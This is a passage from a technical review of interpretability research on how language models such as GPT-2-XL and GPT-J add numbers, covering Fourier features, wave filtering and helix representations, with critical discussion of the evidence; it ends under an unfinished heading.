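The largest number with its own token in GPT-2-XL's vocabulary is 520, so Zhou and colleagues kept both addends at or below 260. They worded each question in one of five ways, chosen at random, such as "Put together 15 and 93. Answer:" or "What is the sum of 15 and 93?". They then fine-tuned the model, continuing its training with 50 passes through 27,400 of these questions, and set aside 3,420 more for validation and another 3,420 for testing. The fine-tuned model answered 99.74% of the test questions correctly, missing about nine.

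There are 34,191 pairs of numbers from 0 to 260 if 15 + 93 and 93 + 15 count as one pair, and the three sets together contain about that many. The test pairs were therefore probably new to the model in either order, in which case it could not have answered them by recalling training answers. But the fine-tuning limits what the experiment can show about pretrained models, because 50 passes through addition questions could have created a method that the original GPT-2-XL did not have.

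### From 15 and 93 to 108

Zhou and colleagues first applied the logit lens to the residual stream after every layer. Between layers 20 and 30, the number with the highest score was rarely the correct answer but often within 10 of it. Exact answers came only in later layers. They take this as a sign that the model calculates the answer rather than simply retrieving it. In earlier work they cite, a single MLP layer turned a country's name into that of its capital, whereas here the answer improved over many layers.

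The logit lens can mislead in the middle of a network because it applies an output matrix that the model uses only after the last layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that in GPT-Neo-2.7B the method favoured some tokens over others until the end of the network. In two other models, its top token was often just the input token in more than half of the layers. The sum could therefore be present in GPT-2-XL before the logit lens reveals it. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) dispute the idea of gradual refinement because their wave-based probes found sums early in other models.

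Zhou and colleagues also applied the logit lens to each attention and MLP layer separately. For "Put together 15 and 93", the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of even numbers, and the one in layer 45 raised the scores of numbers ending in 8. The attention output in layer 40 raised the scores of numbers with the same remainders as the correct answer, 108, modulo 5 and modulo 10. Most MLP layers also gave higher scores to numbers near 108 than to distant ones. Nearly all attention layers produced repeating patterns.

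"Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition" distinguishes two ways a layer can contribute to the answer. In approximation, the layer raises the scores of all numbers close to the correct answer. In classification, it raises the scores of all numbers, however distant, that leave the same remainder as the answer when divided by some number. If the answer is 108, approximation favours 105 and 110 over 308, while classification modulo 10 favours 308 over both because it also ends in 8.

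### How five waves select 108

The next step was to take the Fourier transform of these scores over the candidate answers from 0 to 520. Apart from a constant, which does not affect the prediction, any such set of scores is a sum of waves:

$$L(c) = \sum_{k} R_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{520}\,(c - s_k)\right).$$

Wave $k$ has period $520/k$ and height $R_k$. It peaks at the number $s_k$ and at every full period from there. The model sets $s_k$ by adjusting the mix of a sine and a cosine with that period. If all the waves peak at $a+b$, the formula has the same form as the score in the small network that added modulo 113.

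Zhou and colleagues call a wave high-frequency if $k$ is at least 50, which means its period is 10.4 or less. They averaged the spectra over all test questions and the last 15 layers. In both the attention and MLP outputs, the only high-frequency waves that stood out had periods near 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Some low-frequency waves were also strong, but only in the MLP outputs.

For the question about 15 and 93, they took the five strongest waves in the final logits and added them up. The sum peaked at 108. A simplified example shows why so few waves can be enough. Suppose that the model uses waves of period 2, 2.5, 5, 10 and 520, each with height 1 and a peak at 108:

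| Candidate | Four short waves | Period 520 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 107 or 109 | −0.69 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| 106 or 110 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.81 |
| 103 or 113 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 98 or 118 | 4 | 0.993 | 4.993 |
| 8 or 208 | 4 | 0.35 | 4.35 |
| 368 | 4 | −1 | 3 |

The short waves easily separate 108 from its neighbours, but they give 98, 118 and 368 exactly the same score as 108. Only the long wave distinguishes these numbers, and it scores 108 just 0.007 higher than 98 and 118. A model can increase this lead by increasing the amplitude of its long waves or by using several of them. For example, a wave of period 52 would add 0.65 to the lead. The numbers with the closest scores are still 10 away from 108, so a model that adds in this way should tend to make errors of 10.

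The period-520 wave cannot easily identify the exact answer by itself because its peak is so flat. An error of one degree in its position moves the peak to a different number, while a period-10 wave is still highest at the correct digit if its position is off by less than 18°. Zhou and colleagues tested this by keeping only one wave in the output of every layer. With only the period-2 wave, the model's answer was correctly odd or even in 99.59% of cases. With only the period-520 wave, the model gave the exact answer in about 3.5% of cases, and its predictions formed a bell curve around the correct answer.

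Kantamneni and Tegmark later got a similar result in GPT-J using a straight line instead of a long wave. They placed the numbers along a line inside the model and added two numbers by adding their positions. This was right less than 20% of the time on problems where GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time.

The strong waves in the logits are not very good evidence by themselves, because they could come from the output matrix. GPT-2 normally uses the same table for its input embeddings and $W_U$, and this table already has spikes at the same four periods. If $F$ is the Fourier transform matrix, the spectrum of a layer's scores is $F(W_U h) = (F W_U)h$. Where $F W_U$ is large, almost any vector $h$, even a random one, gives a strong wave. But a random vector would not make the waves peak at the correct answer, so the position of the peaks is more informative than their height, and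 experiments that remove waves are more informative still.

### Filtering waves out of the layers

To remove a set of waves from a layer's output $h$, Zhou and colleagues replaced it with the closest vector that makes no contribution to the logits at those frequencies:

$$\tilde{h} = \arg\min_{y} \lVert y - h \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad B F W_U\, y = 0.$$

Reading the constraint from right to left, $W_U$ turns the vector into a score for each number, $F$ breaks the scores down into waves, and $B$ is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones that selects the unwanted waves. The solution is a projection,

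$$\tilde{h} = N N^\top h,$$

where the columns of $N$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span all the $y$ satisfying the constraint. This is the many-dimensional version of removing a single direction. A low-pass filter removes the short waves and lets the long ones through, while a high-pass filter does the opposite. The constant component always stays.

They applied the filters to all attention layers, all MLP layers, or both, and measured the fine-tuned model's accuracy, which was 99.7% without any filter.

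| Layers filtered | Long waves removed | Short waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP only | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

To add, GPT-2-XL needs the low-frequency Fourier components from its MLP layers and, to a lesser extent, the high-frequency components from its attention layers. It can add without the MLPs' high-frequency components or the attention layers' low-frequency components, though somewhat less well. Removing the MLPs' high-frequency components made the loss about 17 times as large, but accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

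The bottom row also shows that the division of labour between attention and the MLPs is only partial. Removing short waves lowers accuracy by 21 points when only attention loses them and by 2 when only the MLPs do, but by 73 when both do. The MLPs must therefore supply short waves that can partly replace those from attention. Attention likewise supplies long waves that can partly replace those from the MLPs. Removing attention's long waves hardly matters while the MLPs' are intact, but once the MLPs' are gone, it lowers accuracy from 35.9% to 5.9%. In the June 2024 version of the paper, Zhou and colleagues wrote that the MLP layers performed approximation mainly on their own. In the version that appeared at NeurIPS later that year, they added that the attention layers contribute too.

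The errors fit this account closely. Removing the long waves from the MLPs produced only errors that were multiples of 10, such as 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was always right. When the short waves were removed from attention, every error was smaller than 6, so the answers were still approximately the right size but often had the wrong last digit. General damage to the network would be unlikely to produce either pattern.

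A filter could also reduce accuracy simply because it deletes a large part of the vector. The short-wave filter removes several hundred directions, at least four times as many as the long-wave filter. The MLP results provide a partial check on this explanation. The short-wave filter did little harm there and the long-wave filter did a great deal, so the number of directions removed cannot explain the results. Removing the same number of random directions for comparison would have tested this more directly.

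Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that the attention layers perform the modular addition themselves is less clear. They analyzed the last-token position and showed that attention brings the short waves there. But in "Put together 15 and 93. Answer:", several tokens come after 93, and attention can give each of them information about both numbers. An MLP at one of those positions could work out the last digit, and an attention head could then copy the result to the end. A filter at the last position would have the same effect whether attention computed the digit or copied it.

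Filtering also doesn't show how the model combines the waves for 15 with those for 93, because the filters act only on waves over candidate answers. The Clock algorithm, the Pizza algorithm and a lookup table of last digits could all produce such waves.

### Training without pretrained embeddings

Zhou and colleagues next asked whether the waves came from pretraining or from the addition questions. The number embeddings of GPT-2-XL had the spikes both before and after fine-tuning, and those of two other pretrained models, RoBERTa and Phi-2, had similar ones. They then trained GPT-2-XL from random weights on only the addition questions, with 500 passes through the data instead of 50.

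This model reached 94.44% accuracy on the test set, and all its answers were within 2 of the correct one. Neither its number embeddings nor its logits had any outlying short waves, and the MLP in layer 40 alone determined its predictions. Zhou and colleagues describe it as approximating without classifying. If so, approximation alone can reach this accuracy when there are only 521 possible answers. Short waves are therefore not necessary for reasonably good addition in this range, but the pretrained model, which used them, made far fewer errors.

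The difference was much larger for GPT-2-small, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters. Trained from random weights, it answered only 53.95% of the test questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues then gave it the pretrained model's token embeddings, kept them fixed during training, and started all other weights at random. Accuracy rose to 100%, and the model learned much faster. They got the same outcome with each of five random seeds. With the pretrained embeddings, strong short waves also appeared in the attention and MLP outputs of most layers.

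This transplant is good evidence that pretrained embeddings contain something useful for addition, and that a network can learn to use it from addition questions alone. It doesn't show that the waves are the useful part, because pretrained embeddings also contain information about size. When Zhou and colleagues grouped GPT-2's number embeddings, the numbers clustered by magnitude as well as by whether they were multiples of 10. A network with frozen embeddings also has less to learn, since it doesn't need to find a good vector for each number. Transplanting embeddings without their periodic part, or with only that part, would separate these explanations, but Zhou and colleagues did not report such a test. The waves in the transplanted model's layers don't show this either, because some of them would appear whatever the network learned if the frozen embedding table also serves as the output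 matrix, as is normal in GPT-2.

Their result for training from scratch may not hold in general, since Fu and colleagues later found that what a model learns from single-token sums depends on the optimizer and random seed.

### Other tasks and unmodified models

The waves did not depend on the wording of the questions, since Zhou and colleagues found the same four periods with sums in the form "15,93+". They also fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on multiplication with products up to 10,000, and it reached 74.58% accuracy on the validation set. The periods that stood out for multiplication were 2, 2.5, about 3.3, 5 and 10, which are all five periods that a last-digit code can have. Many of these products need more than one token, so this spectrum is harder to interpret than the one for addition.

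Zhou and colleagues then tested two models they had not fine-tuned, GPT-J and Microsoft's 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2. Neither could do the task when given only the question, so each prompt included four worked examples. In both models, the outputs of the last 15 layers had outlying waves with periods near 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. This makes it less likely that fine-tuning created the waves in GPT-2-XL. But the researchers applied their filters only to GPT-2-XL, so they did not show that GPT-J or Phi-2 depends on these waves.

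The mistakes of GPT-J and Phi-2 provide some further evidence. Of their wrong answers, 93% of GPT-J's and 73% of Phi-2's differed from the correct one by a multiple of 10, compared with about 10% if errors of every size were equally likely. One would expect such errors from a model with reliable short waves and less reliable long ones, and GPT-2-XL made the same kind when the long waves were removed from its MLPs.

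### Errors in multiples of ten in closed models

Zhou and colleagues could not examine the internal states of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Google's PaLM-2, because the companies had not released the weights. They could only ask these models addition questions, this time without worked examples, and look at the mistakes:

| Model | Errors that are multiples of 10 |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 100% |
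| PaLM-2 | 87% |
| GPT-J | 93% |
| Phi-2 | 73% |

Zhou and colleagues hypothesize from this similarity that Fourier features also matter in the closed models. The evidence is purely behavioural, and other methods of addition would produce the same pattern. For example, someone who adds 47 and 38 column by column and forgets to carry the 1 gets 75, which is off by exactly 10. They also don't report how many errors there were, so the figures of 100% may be based on only a few.

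The pattern occurs in later models. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 questions that each asked for the sum of seven numbers, with totals below 1,000. Most of the wrong answers were off by exact multiples of 10 or 100. On sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last one. GPT-4o showed similar trends on sums of 20 numbers.

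Levy and Geva explain these errors differently. They argue that the model represents each digit separately, on its own circle, so it can get the hundreds digit wrong and still get the tens and units right. Zhou and colleagues argue that the long waves represent the size of the whole number. Both accounts predict errors in multiples of 10, but they differ on which multiples should be common. If the model uses long waves, the most likely wrong answers for a sum of 108 are 98 and 118, and errors of 100 should be much rarer than errors of 10. If the model encodes each digit separately, there is no reason to expect 208 to be a less common mistake than 118.

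## Early 2025: numbers fitted to a helix in GPT-J

Zhou and colleagues filtered out waves over candidate answers in GPT-2-XL. This did not show how a model stores the two numbers it has to add, or whether a model without fine-tuning needs waves to add them. In February 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark addressed both questions in the pretrained models GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

They asked each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models did much better with a short instruction before each sum, so GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B were given "Output ONLY a number." and Llama-3.1-8B was given "The following is a correct addition problem." GPT-J answered 80.5% of the sums correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. All three were less accurate with larger numbers. Most of the analysis concerns GPT-J, even though Llama scored higher, because GPT-J's neurons have no gates,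 which makes them easier to interpret.

### Waves and a line after the first layer

Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on 360 single-token numbers and recorded the residual stream after layer 0, the first layer. They used this layer's output instead of the embedding table because earlier work showed that layer 0 matters for numerical tasks. The Fourier transform of the recorded vectors had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, along with many strong low-frequency components. The distances between the vectors for 0 to 99 also rose and fell with a period of 10.

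The period-2 spike vanished when Kantamneni and Tegmark used 361 numbers instead of 360. This probably has more to do with the transform than with GPT-J. An odd–even wave has frequency 1/2, which, with 361 numbers, is exactly halfway between two of the frequencies the transform tests, 180/361 and 181/361. Only about 64% of the wave's amplitude appears at each. Periods 5 and 10 are much closer to a tested frequency, so they lose less amplitude. Kantamneni and Tegmark count this sensitivity as a limitation and rely on their later experiments to show that period 2 matters.

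For the straight line, they used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. The numbers from 0 to 99 lie in order and nearly evenly spaced along the first direction. In a blog post about the work, Subhash Kantamneni also argues for including a line because it is hard to see how a model could tell which of two numbers is greater from periodic features alone.

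A line would not be accurate enough for addition, though. The best linear fit had an $R^2$ of 0.997, but for numbers spread evenly from 0 to 99 that still leaves a typical error of about 1.6, and an error of 1 makes a sum wrong. This is why adding positions on the line usually failed.

### Nine functions of a number

The proposed formula for the vector at the token $a$, just before layer $l$, is

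$$h_a^l = C\,B(a)^\top,$$

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\right].$$

$B(a)$ lists the number and its coordinates on the four circles. For 27 it is

$$B(27) = [27,\ -1,\ 0,\ -0.81,\ 0.59,\ -0.31,\ -0.95,\ -0.13,\ 0.99].$$

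The matrix $C$ has nine columns, each a direction in GPT-J's 4,096-dimensional residual stream. The formula multiplies each direction by the corresponding value and adds the results. The direction for the period-2 sine contributes nothing to the sum, since that sine is zero for every whole number.

The numbers from 0 to 99 would form an ordinary helix with ten turns if there were only the line and the period-10 circle. The helix is called "generalized" because it has four circles sharing one line, which don't fit into three dimensions.

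Kantamneni and Tegmark took periods 2, 5 and 10 from the Fourier spectrum, but period 100 was partly a guess. They chose it because the slow waves were strong and because people write numbers in base 10. A Fourier transform over 360 numbers cannot test period 100, since the closest periods it includes are 90 and 120. The strong slow waves are also hard to interpret, because a straight line over a finite range produces them too.

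To find $C$, they first reduced the vectors at the token $a$ to 100 principal components. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vector at $a$ cannot depend on $b$. There are therefore only 100 different vectors, and the reduction loses no information. They then used linear regression to find the coefficients that best predict the 100 components from the nine functions, and reversed the reduction to turn these coefficients into directions in the full residual stream. They repeated the fit at every layer and with every combination of one to four circles.

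In the fitted $C$, waves with longer periods generally had larger magnitudes. The nine directions were mostly perpendicular to one another, but the direction for the line overlapped with the one for the period-100 sine.

### Swapping in the fitted vector

To find out whether the formula keeps what GPT-J needs, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched its predictions into the model. In the earlier example, $C\,B(37)^\top$ replaces the vector at the token 12 in "12+45=", and the score is the rise in the logit of 82. They used only sums that the model gets right. For comparison, they patched in the real vector for 37, its first nine principal components, a fit with circles but no line, and a polynomial with the terms $a, a^2, \dots, a^9$. These are the scores at the layer where each did best:

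| Replacement vector | Rise in logit | Share of full effect |
|---|---|---|
| Real vector | 8.34 | 100% |
| Helix | 7.21 | 86% |
| Circles only | 6.83 | 82% |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 | 74% |
| Polynomial | 3.09 | 37% |

The comparison with principal components is the most impressive. No nine-dimensional approximation captures more of the variance in the vectors than the first nine principal components, so the helix does better because it keeps variation that matters more for addition. One plausible reason is that the short waves, which determine the last digit, are small enough that the first nine components may miss some of them.

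The degree-9 polynomial fails because it can cross zero at most nine times, while a period-10 wave crosses zero 20 times between 0 and 99. The polynomial can fit the size of a number but not its last digit.

Because logits are on a logarithmic scale, the helix is further from the real vector than it might seem from the 86% figure. If all other logits stayed the same, a rise of 8.34 would multiply the odds of 82 by about 4,200, and a rise of 7.21 by about 1,350. The formula leaves out something useful for addition.

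All the fits did much worse on the input to layer 0, which comes straight from the embedding table, than on the input to layer 1. The formula therefore mainly describes GPT-J's representation of the number after the first layer has processed it. Kantamneni and Tegmark obtained similar results for the second number, $b$. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, the helix and the circles beat the other fits for most numbers of circles. With one circle, the best period for Pythia was 100. The best pair was 10 and 100, and the best set of three was 5, 10 and 100.

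### How much the line contributes

Without the line, the shape would be a closed loop instead of a helix. All four periods divide 100, so the four circles alone would bring the curve back to its starting point after 100 steps and make 99 and 0 as close together as 27 and 28. Yet removing the line lowers the score only from 7.21 to 6.83, a drop of less than 5% of the full effect. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that GPT-J adds mainly with the periodic features.

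The period-100 circle can partly replace the line, so the small gap doesn't show that the line is unimportant. For $a$ from 0 to 99, the correlation between $a$ and $\sin(2\pi a/100)$ is −0.78, so the sine can account for about 60% of the variance in $a$. This correlation also makes it difficult to separate the contributions of the line and the circle by regression, and may explain why their fitted directions overlap. A general method for comparing candidate shapes has the same difficulty. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) reports that rival shapes often have similar scores, and that choosing one takes further evidence, such as a statistical test.

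Addition may also be the wrong task for detecting the line. A model needs the order of two numbers to compare them, but Kantamneni and Tegmark tested no comparison tasks. According to *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (2026), Hindupur and colleagues (2026) showed that language models compare numbers along linear directions even though the numbers lie on curved shapes.

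It is also unclear whether the line is evenly spaced. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) finds that differences in the logarithm of the numbers explain 55 to 63% of the variance in the distances between their vectors, which would place 10 and 20 about as far apart as 40 and 80. It cites Zhu and colleagues (2025), whose probes worked best with a linear scale, and suggests that a compressed scale could still be straight enough locally for linear probes to succeed. In GPT-J, distances grew in proportion to the difference between numbers from 0 to 9, but more slowly over the full range from 0 to 99. A compressed line could explain this, but so could a helix with an evenly spaced line, because two points on a circle can never be further apart than its diameter.

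### Held-out numbers, shuffled numbers and ablation

With nine functions for 100 numbers, the regression might fit well just because it is flexible, so Kantamneni and Tegmark ran two tests. They fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched in its predictions for the other 20%, and the helix and the circles still did better than principal components. They also shuffled which number went with which vector before fitting, and the resulting "helix" had no useful effect on the answer. The formula therefore depends on a real regularity in how GPT-J arranges numbers.

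These controls don't establish that the regularity is circular. If 47 is held out, the fit still uses 37, 57 and other numbers ending in 7. It could predict 47 fairly well even if GPT-J represented each last digit with an unrelated direction, because waves of period 2, 5 and 10 capture much of the variation among those directions.

Patching shows that the helix is largely sufficient for addition. To test whether it is necessary, Kantamneni and Tegmark deleted only the helix directions from the vector at $a$. This hurt addition about as much as deleting the whole vector, so GPT-J depends on this small subspace when it adds, and the rest of the vector is not enough on its own. But the ablation removes everything in the subspace, whatever its shape, so it doesn't show how GPT-J arranges the information there.

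### Subtraction, division and three other tasks

If the helix were GPT-J's complete representation of a number, it should work equally well for other calculations. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it again on five more tasks, on which GPT-J's accuracy ranged from 80% to 98%:

| Task | Real vector | Nine principal components | Helix | Circles only | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 2.93 |
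| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 4.55 |
| $a \times 1.5$, for even $a$ | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 4.84 |
| $a \bmod 2$ | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 2.98 |

On subtraction, the helix recovers 95% of the full effect, an even better result than on addition. Principal components do better than the helix on division, multiplication and the equation.

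For division by 5, the helix does no better than the polynomial. This makes some sense because the answer depends mostly on the size of $a$ and changes only once every five numbers. Multiplication by 1.5 is harder to explain. The last digit of the answer depends on more than the last digit of $a$ (4 gives 6 but 14 gives 21), so a period of 20 might help, but Kantamneni and Tegmark did not test one.

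The equation is the most informative failure because solving $x - 37 = 0$ requires no arithmetic, only repeating 37. Yet the helix recovers just 68% of the effect, and the nine principal components recover 71%. A substantial part of what identifies the token 37 must therefore lie outside both, and this part seems to matter more when GPT-J copies a number than when it adds one.

All the scores for $a \bmod 2$ are low, probably because there are only two possible answers and the corrupted prompt often has the same answer as the clean prompt. The helix scores higher here than the real vector it was fitted to, so small differences in this row mean little. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that GPT-J uses the helix for addition and may use additional structure for other tasks.

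### The break between 99 and 100

When Kantamneni and Tegmark included three-digit numbers, the first principal component jumped sharply at 100. They inferred that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers in a different space and fitted the helix only to 0 through 99. But almost half of the 10,000 sums are 100 or more, so a helix fitted to the numbers being added may not fit the answers.

Similar breaks exist in other models. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, measured distances between number vectors in six models, including versions of Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen. One prediction of these distances used only the difference between the numbers' logarithms. The other added a fixed amount when one number had more digits than the other, and it was more accurate in all six models, at both 10 and 100. The improvement was 4 to 13 times as large at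 100 as at 10. An artificial boundary at 150 gave almost no improvement, and one at 15 gave none.

The two Llama models also showed the effect, although each represents 99 and 100 as single tokens, so splitting numbers into more tokens can't be the only cause. The break at 10 matters for the helix because it falls inside the range Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted. In Cacioli's models, the step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as nearby steps. GPT-J was not among them, but if it has the same break, a formula made of a line and smooth waves won't capture it.

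A visible break between one-digit and two-digit numbers does not necessarily affect what a model does. In Llama 3, Cacioli shifted the vectors along the direction that separates the two groups and measured how confidently the model chose the larger of two numbers. The shift had a large effect at layer 5 and almost none at layer 16, where the break was more pronounced.

### Weekdays, months and single directions

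Many researchers work from the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that a network stores each concept as one direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes a strong version, which covers all features, from a weak version, which covers some. Kantamneni and Tegmark present the helix as evidence against the strong version because its period-10 circle needs two directions.

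The helix study built on *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), which had found circles for weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each internal vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They grouped entries that pointed in similar directions and examined the vectors each group could reconstruct. In one group's vectors, the weekdays lay in order around a circle, and in another's, the months did. Researchers dispute whether models calculate with these circles. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) argues that Llama answers arithmetic questions about weekdays and months with base-10 addition.

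Engels and colleagues also defined when several dimensions count as a single feature. A feature is reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into statistically independent parts, like latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, like a separate direction for each breed of dog. A circle does neither, because the cosine restricts the sine to at most two values. By this definition, the period-2 and period-5 parts of the helix are separate features, since knowing that a number below 100 is odd doesn't help predict its remainder modulo 5. A code with a separate direction for each last digit would reduce to ten one-dimensional features. The strong hypothesis could still be true if GPT-J used such a code, so it matters whether GPT-J really has circles.

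In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah suggested that it is more natural to speak of a multidimensional feature if intermediate values have intermediate positions, for example if midnight on Tuesday lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. Kantamneni and Tegmark adapted this idea to test whether the representation of numbers is continuous. They fitted a helix with only the period-100 circle to all numbers that do not end in 3, then projected 3, 13, 23 and so on up to 93 onto it. Each landed roughly where it should, with 93 between 89 and 95.

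This is good evidence that GPT-J represents numbers in order, but the period-100 circle mostly reflects size, so any smooth representation of size would pass this test. The period-10 circle would have been a harder test. If GPT-J had a separate direction for each last digit, a fit made without numbers ending in 3 would place those numbers near the centre of the circle instead of between the numbers ending in 2 and those ending in 4.

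Even the weekday circle may not be continuous. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" and "very late" move a weekday towards its neighbours. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced this effect, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved the days by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved them about as much. Pushing a weekday halfway to the next one along the circle changed the hour the model predicted for an event by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large push in another direction changed it by one to two hours. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. They did not test numbers, but GPT-J's helix was also fitted to a finite set of whole numbers, and nobody has shown that a point halfway between 27 and 28 has any meaning in the model.

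Part of the disagreement is about the word "linear". Olah separates the claim that features are one-dimensional from the claim that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling, and considers the second more important. A circle can satisfy the second claim without being one-dimensional. Others defend one-dimensional features. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that circles of months can arise when a network compresses one-dimensional features, and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) recovers such shapes from the strengths of one-dimensional features alone.

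The helix formula allows either reading. It gives each of its nine functions its own direction, so one can describe the helix as nine one-dimensional features. This description omits the fact that the nine values cannot vary independently, since a single number determines them all.

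## Early 2025: the Clock account of how GPT-J adds

The helix describes how GPT-J represents one number. To add, the model has to turn the representations of two numbers into a representation of their sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that it does this with a form of the Clock, the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found in a one-layer transformer. Their account has four stages:

1. GPT-J represents $a$ and $b$ as helices at their own tokens.
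2. A small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies both helices to the last token, "=".
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18, with help from a few heads, combine the two helices into a helix for $a+b$.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 and a few late heads turn this helix into logits.

The patching experiments with fitted helices support the first stage. The evidence for the other three stages comes from the last-token position, and it is weakest for the third, where the addition takes place.

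### 37 + 45 on four circles

On each circle, the angle of the sum is the total of the two angles, minus any full turns:

| Period | Angle of 37 | Angle of 45 | Angle of the sum | Possible answers at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | all even numbers |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | 2, 7, 12, …, 82, … |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | 2, 12, 22, …, 82, … |
| 100 | 133.2° | 162° | 295.2° | 82, 182 |

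The model then has to score the candidate answers. In the simplest readout, all four circles have equal weight and candidate $c$ receives

$$\sum_{T \in \{2,5,10,100\}} \cos\frac{2\pi(82-c)}{T}.$$

| Candidate $c$ | Periods 2, 5 and 10 | Period 100 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 81 or 83 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 72 or 92 | 3 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 32 or 132 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| 182 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

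Because the period-100 circle adds 37 and 45 as whole numbers, this method never carries a 1 from the units to the tens. The period-100 circle puts 82 slightly ahead of 72 and 92, and the shorter circles only make the result more precise, ruling out 81 and 83.

### Telling 82 from 182

The circles cannot distinguish 82 from 182, because all four periods divide 100. For example, 94 + 88 gives the same four angles as 37 + 45. With addends up to 99, the answers run from 0 to 198, so every answer except 99 shares its angles with the answer 100 above or below it.

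The model therefore needs the helix's straight-line component or a wave with a longer period to distinguish 82 from 182. The straight-line component can be imprecise, since the two candidates are 100 apart. It only has to raise the scores of small numbers relative to large ones when the sum is below 100, and do the reverse otherwise. A wave of period 200 would also work, because 82 and 182 lie opposite each other on its circle.

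Kantamneni and Tegmark found some evidence of such a wave and suggest that it separates two-digit from three-digit answers. Many of the neurons with the largest direct influence on the logits raise and lower the scores of candidates with a period of about 200. This evidence is weak because any slow trend in the scores would also show up at the longest period in the Fourier transform, which is 199 for the 199 candidates from 0 to 198.

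### Why a line might not be enough

Ordinary addition is a linear operation, so GPT-J could in principle add positions along the line without using the circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that this would require too much precision. In their test, they fitted the line to 50 principal components of the vectors after layer 0 and counted a result as correct if it was closer to the position of the true sum than to that of any other number. For sums below 100, this method was correct less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J.

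A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the line's typical error of 1.6 per number grows to about 2.2 when two numbers are added, and the total falls within 0.5 of the true sum about 18% of the time. Reaching 80% would require positions nearly six times as precise, with an $R^2$ of about 0.9999 instead of 0.997.

Kantamneni and Tegmark compare the line to a slide rule and the circles to decimal digits, which tolerate small errors. They call the test preliminary. It uses one line after one layer, and later layers could represent size more precisely. It also does not show how much the line contributes when a model combines it with the circles, as the model must to choose between 82 and 182.

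### Total, direct and indirect effects

To find the components that add, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched the outputs of attention heads and MLPs at "=" from a clean run into a corrupted one. The total effect of MLP 18, for example, is how much the correct answer's logit rises when the MLP's clean output replaces the corrupted one and all later layers respond to the change. Its direct effect is the part that reaches the logits without passing through any later component. The rest, its indirect effect, passes through later components such as MLP 19. They measured the direct effect with path patching, which changes MLP 18's output only along the direct path to the logits. A component that helps compute the sum should have a mostly indirect effect, while one that writes out the answer should have a mostly direct effect.

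They also replaced the entire vector at "=" with fitted helices. At some layers, a helix for $a+b$ alone, with nine functions, restored the correct answer better than the first 27 principal components of the real vectors did. They regard this as compelling evidence for the Clock, because the algorithm's central step is computing the helix for $a+b$.

The result identifies the form in which GPT-J stores the sum. But any model that answers correctly, whatever method it uses to add, must have something at "=" that determines $a+b$ by the last layers. The comparison with principal components also favours the helix in the middle layers, because much of the variation there may concern $a$ and $b$ separately, and principal components describe it whether or not the answer depends on it.

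### Twenty attention heads

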